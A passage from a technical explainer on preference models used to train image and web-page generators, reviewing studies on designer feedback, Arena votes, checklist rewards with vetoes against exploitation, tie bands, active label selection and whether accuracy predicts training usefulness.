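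A λ of 5 would keep them below 3%, but it would also weaken the effect of correct scores. An image that really is one point better would become only 1.2 times as common relative to the others, instead of 2.7 times. The right strength also varies between generators. In Jena and colleagues' experiments with PickScore, the larger Stable Diffusion XL produced good images at a setting of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1.

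## What happens when preference models are used

When a generator is trained with a preference model, the result depends on the prompts, the training method and the people who judge it, as well as on the model's scores. So improvement alone doesn't show that the scores were right. The most useful evidence comes from comparing generators that differ only in the scores used to train them.

### Apple's preference model for interface designs

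Wu and colleagues trained a separate preference model on each of their four kinds of designer feedback. They started from a version of UIClip that had not been trained on human choices, and froze all but its last layer. They used the same kind of margin loss as Peng and colleagues, max(0, rejected score − chosen score + margin), with a margin of 0.01. The paper prints the formula with the two scores swapped, presumably by mistake. Minimising that version would teach the model to score the rejected page higher, which contradicts the paper's description.

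The designers saw only the eight pages that UIClip scored highest out of 32, so their feedback covered few badly broken pages. But the finished model had to score all 32 candidates for each new description. To score a page with overlapping text, for example, it would have had to extrapolate from feedback on mostly decent pages. Wu and colleagues therefore drew extra pairs from all 32 candidates and labelled the page with the higher UIClip score as the winner. They mixed these pairs into the training data with a probability of 0.5. A random pair from the 32 has a 94% chance of including at least one page that the designers never saw.

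This is a sensible fix, because UIClip was trained on websites with artificial defects and is probably right about most broken pages. But the extra labels also include its mistakes, which designers had no chance to correct. If UIClip wrongly ranks an unusual but attractive login page twentieth out of 32, the filter hides that page from the designers, and the extra pairs train the new model to rank it below most of the others. An ensemble trained on the same labels would probably make the same mistake.

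The score also includes a safeguard against empty pages. The model compares each screenshot with a combination of three descriptions:

$$v = v_{\text{well designed}} - 0.45\, v_{\text{poorly designed}} - 0.05\, v_{\text{empty}}$$

Each v is the list of numbers the text encoder produces for a description. Wu and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error, so this part of the score doesn't come from designers' choices either.

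### Generators trained on designer feedback

To train the generators, Wu and colleagues produced about 400,000 pages, 32 for each of some 11,600 descriptions. For each description, they paired the highest-scoring page with a random one and fine-tuned the generators to make the higher-scoring page's code more probable relative to the other's. Picking the best of 32 favours pages that the preference model overrates, but the generators could still improve if the scores were right often enough.

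The 21 designers each spent 10.5 minutes on each kind of feedback, or about 3.7 hours per kind in total, so the comparison holds designer time constant.

| Feedback behind the scores | Designer annotations | Generator compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | Slightly worse, and the worst of all six |
| Comments | 152 | No better |
| Sketches | 181 | Better, and the best of all six |
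| Revisions | 64 | Better |
| None, UIClip alone | 0 | Better |

The sixth generator in the comparison was the original, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Six members of the research team chose between screenshots from two generators without knowing which had made which. They made 405 choices, about 27 for each pair of generators. The paper shows 95% bootstrap intervals only in a chart, so the margins of error given here are rough calculations that assume the choices are independent. Each generator took part in about 135 comparisons, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of about 8 points. For a single pair of generators, the margin is about 19 points. The contrast between sketches and rankings therefore deserves more weight than small differences in the middle of the order.

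The generator fine-tuned with UIClip alone is the most informative comparison, because it went through the same process without any designer feedback. It improved on the original, so some of the benefit of the sketch and revision models may come from UIClip's ability to recognise obvious flaws. The ranking model did worse than UIClip alone, which suggests that more than a thousand noisy choices did some harm. Wu and colleagues attribute the order of the results to a trade-off between quality and quantity, since researchers agreed with revisions more often than with sketches, but there were almost three times as many sketches.

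That explanation is plausible, but the preference models also differed in how often their training data was repeated. Training lasted 100 steps of 32 pairs. If half the pairs came from designers, each ranking appeared about 1.5 times and each revision about 25 times. Also, every preferred page in the sketch data was a language model's rewrite, so the preference model could have learned to favour any rewritten page. The comment data was produced in much the same way but led to no gain, which is evidence against this. A test with rewrites that ignored the designers' notes would separate the two explanations.

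Another weakness is that the judges belonged to the team that proposed the method and could have recognised a familiar style even with the generators' names hidden. They also judged screenshots, so the results don't show whether the pages became easier to use.

Wu and colleagues used the sketch model to train two other generators, a smaller version of Qwen2.5-Coder and the newer Qwen3-Coder. Both improved, even though their pages looked quite different from those the designers had annotated. The judges preferred the fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder to GPT-5, but GPT-5 had not been trained on the prompt template used in the test. The paper gives no count of judgements for this second comparison. Qwen3-Coder without any designer feedback did much better than the best fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, so using a newer generator mattered more than the feedback.

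### Five million votes and two image generators

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used far more human choices in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. The votes came from Arena, a public site where visitors compare images by anonymous generators. After removing careless voters and poor prompts, they had about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators. They added a linear head to Qwen3.6-27B, a model that accepts text and images, and trained the resulting Bradley–Terry model on these votes.

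Despite the large number of votes, the score still wasn't safe to optimise alone. When Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on it, the score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell. The generator increasingly left out things specified in the prompt. Training on PickScore led to the same problem.

They therefore added two checklist scores. One counts how many requested details appear in the image, using about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt. The other penalises unrequested additions, but only when the prompt requires strict adherence. The table shows how often AI judges preferred the trained generator's images to the original's on 1,000 prompts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

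| Training scores | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% (48.0–53.3) | 41.7% (39.4–44.1) |
| Requested details only | 36.6% (34.0–39.2) | 36.7% (34.4–39.0) |
| Preference and both checklists | 64.2% (61.7–66.6) | 56.1% (53.9–58.4) |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% (60.9–66.0) | 56.7% (54.4–58.9) |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% (63.5–68.3) | 57.2% (54.9–59.5) |

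The preference score and the checklists clearly work better together than either alone. The percentages are probably a little high, because Ban and colleagues tested five checkpoints from each training run on these prompts and reported the best one. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the averaged generator still won 60.1% of the time. The intervals don't include variation between training runs, because each setting had only one run.

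Ban and colleagues added the vetoes in the table to counter exploitation that remained after they introduced the checklists. They examined 205 failures of their best generator and found two recurring problems. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made images photorealistic even when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector for each problem. For garbled text, an AI judge looks at the image alone. For photorealism, the judge compares the image with one from the original generator, seeing the pair in both orders.

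When a detector finds a problem in an image, the veto sets the image's preference score to zero if it is positive and leaves it unchanged if it is negative. Scores are relative to the batch average, so a flagged image can't score above average. Passing the check earns no extra reward. When Ban and colleagues instead added a reward for passing, the win rate judged by Gemini was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

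The veto didn't improve the overall win rate, but it changed what the generator won on. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3%, and faithfulness to the prompt for 16%, up from 9%. This is modest evidence that the veto limited the known exploits. The veto can't catch an exploit that nobody has noticed, and the preference score, the checklist judge and the detectors may share blind spots because they all use the same base model, Qwen3.6-27B.

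The strongest evidence of a real gain comes from votes on Arena's live leaderboard, where visitors didn't know which generator made each image. FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, a 69-point gain that corresponds to winning about 60% of votes against the original. Another generator, Ideogram 4, rose by about 20 points, which corresponds to 53%. If the published margins are independent 95% intervals, the gains are 69 ± 19 and 20 ± 14 points.

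These votes show that Arena's visitors preferred images produced by the complete method, but not how much the preference model contributed, because Ban and colleagues entered only generators trained with the combined scores. The voters also came from the same site as the training data, so the results are weak evidence of what people with different tastes would prefer.

*Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* also combines scores for web pages, but without a model trained on human choices. It uses a syntax check, GPT-5's rating of a full-page screenshot, and a software agent that tries out the page. The agent can find a button that looks fine in the screenshot but doesn't work. However, it gives a zero whenever an interaction fails, so a page also loses points when the failure is the agent's own mistake.

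### Treating small score gaps as ties

A simpler precaution is to ignore score gaps below a fixed size. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Navigator*, describe an agent that repeatedly edits or regenerates an image and uses a general multimodal model to score each attempt. Following the prompt counts for 70% of the score and visual quality for 30%. When they compared the scores with people's judgments, they treated any gap below 0.3 as a tie. The example scores in the paper range from 2.60 to 4.91.

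Eight people made 320 judgements on pairs of images, with the option to declare a tie. Excluding ties, the scorer agreed with them about 70.3% of the time. The researchers deliberately sampled pairs from four ranges of score gap, so this figure applies to that mixture, not to the pairs the agent would normally encounter. If a quarter of the judgements fell in each range, about 240 were outside the tie band, and the margin of error is at least 6 percentage points.

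Like any rule based on the score gap, a tie band can catch contested pairs but misses confident guesses. For a Bradley–Terry model, a tie band covering gaps of up to 0.3 would include probabilities from 0.43 to 0.57. A gap of 0.3 between a general model's ratings doesn't correspond to a probability in this way, so the researchers would need to compare the scorer's accuracy inside and outside the band to find out whether 0.3 is a good cut-off.

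For the prompt "a photo of a bus above a boat", the agent first made a bus floating in the air above a boat, which scored 3.30 because the scorer penalized it as physically implausible. The final image, with the bus resting on a larger boat, scored 4.85. The gap of 1.55 is well outside the tie band, but it depends on the assumption that the user wanted a physically plausible scene, and some users would have been happy with the floating bus.

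Liu and colleagues use the band only to compare the scorer with people. The agent itself delivers the highest-scoring image, however small its lead. In the bus example, the second attempt had already scored 4.82, so the last two images would have counted as a tie under the band, and using it could have avoided a round of generation.

### Choosing the next pairs for people to judge

Developers can also use uncertainty to decide which pairs of outputs to show people. They pick the pairs on which the predictions of an ensemble's models differ most, retrain the models on people's choices, and repeat.

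The earlier example with contrast and density shows how much labeling time this could save. About 100 choices between pages that differed in density greatly reduced the uncertainty. If only one pair in 100 differs in density, collecting that many choices from random pairs takes about 10,000 labels. At nine seconds a choice, that takes 25 hours instead of 15 minutes. This is the ideal case, since it requires an ensemble that disagrees about density and little else.

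This rule has helped less consistently in practice. Christiano and colleagues compared it with random selection in 2017 and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. Gleave and Irving later found no benefit for text summaries.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changed the rule to favour pairs that combine high ensemble uncertainty with high predicted scores. On ten simulated robot tasks, its average success rate over the course of training was 76.1%. Removing only this rule lowered the average to 69.3% and lowered the rate on every task. The rule also did better than selecting by disagreement or entropy alone on the harder tasks tested.

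These results come from conditions that favour active selection. The simulator labelled each pair using the task's true reward, so active selection couldn't waste labels on differences in taste. The model also received measurements of the robot's position instead of rendered video. Nabail and colleagues compared success rates for a fixed number of labels, so their results don't give the number of labels that active selection saved.

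For images and web pages, a reduction in the number of choices needed could be measured directly by counting how many it takes to reach the same held-out accuracy. But ImageReward's accuracy rose so little between 1,000 and 4,000 requests that detecting a reduction would require thousands of independent test pairs. Those pairs should be a random sample, because pairs chosen for their uncertainty would be unusually hard.

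When a preference model will be used to train a generator, it makes sense to favour high-scoring pages when choosing what people label. Training pushes the generator towards such pages, so the model's mistakes about them do the most damage. If people judge the highest-scoring pages after each round, they have a chance to reject an overrated design before the generator produces it everywhere. Some labels should go to high-scoring pages even when the members of an ensemble agree on them, because the members can all make the same mistake.

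### Whether accuracy predicts usefulness in training

A more accurate preference model doesn't always train a generator better. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training can be extremely slow if the model gives nearly the same score to everything the generator usually produces, even when it ranks every pair correctly.

Suppose a generator produces four login pages with equal probability and learns by adjusting one number per page, which controls how often that page appears. The push on page i is

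$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where pᵢ is the page's probability, rᵢ its score and r̄ the average score.

| | Page A | Page B | Page C | Page D | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accurate model's score | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| Less accurate model's score | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 of 6 |

At the same step size, true quality initially rises 80 times faster with the less accurate model because its scores are further apart. If training continued indefinitely, that model would lead the generator to page B, while the more accurate one would lead it to page A. A developer who stops training early may therefore get a better generator from the less accurate model.

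In this example, multiplying the accurate model's scores by 100 would solve the problem, and some training methods make a similar adjustment automatically. Wu and colleagues use only the order of the scores to form their training pairs, so the size of the gaps doesn't matter. Ban and colleagues divide the scores by their standard deviation across a batch, but a prompt whose images all score nearly the same still has little influence compared with other prompts. Razin and colleagues also show that a model can separate one generator's outputs well and another's poorly, so its usefulness depends on the generator. Their experiments use text models with up to 8 billion parameters.

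For images, some of a preference model's held-out accuracy may also come from recognising which generator made each image. That ability is useless when the model is used to train a generator, because all the images it scores then come from that generator. A more relevant test would use pairs of images from the generator the developer plans to train.

Ban and colleagues provide some evidence on images, although they don't report their preference model's held-out accuracy. They saved versions of the model during training and used each to train FLUX.2-dev. The generator's win rate, as judged by Gemini, was 53.7% with the version trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. More votes seem to help, but the 10,000-vote version had only about ten training updates, so training longer on the same votes might have produced a better model. The difference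 between 100,000 and 500,000 votes is well within the margin of error.

Which preference model was more useful also depended on the judge. With both checklists in place, the generator trained on Arena's votes had a win rate of 64.2% under Gemini, and the one trained with PickScore had 58.1%. Under GPT-5.4 the order reversed, with 56.1% for Arena and 61.1% for PickScore, so a single accuracy figure could not have predicted both results.
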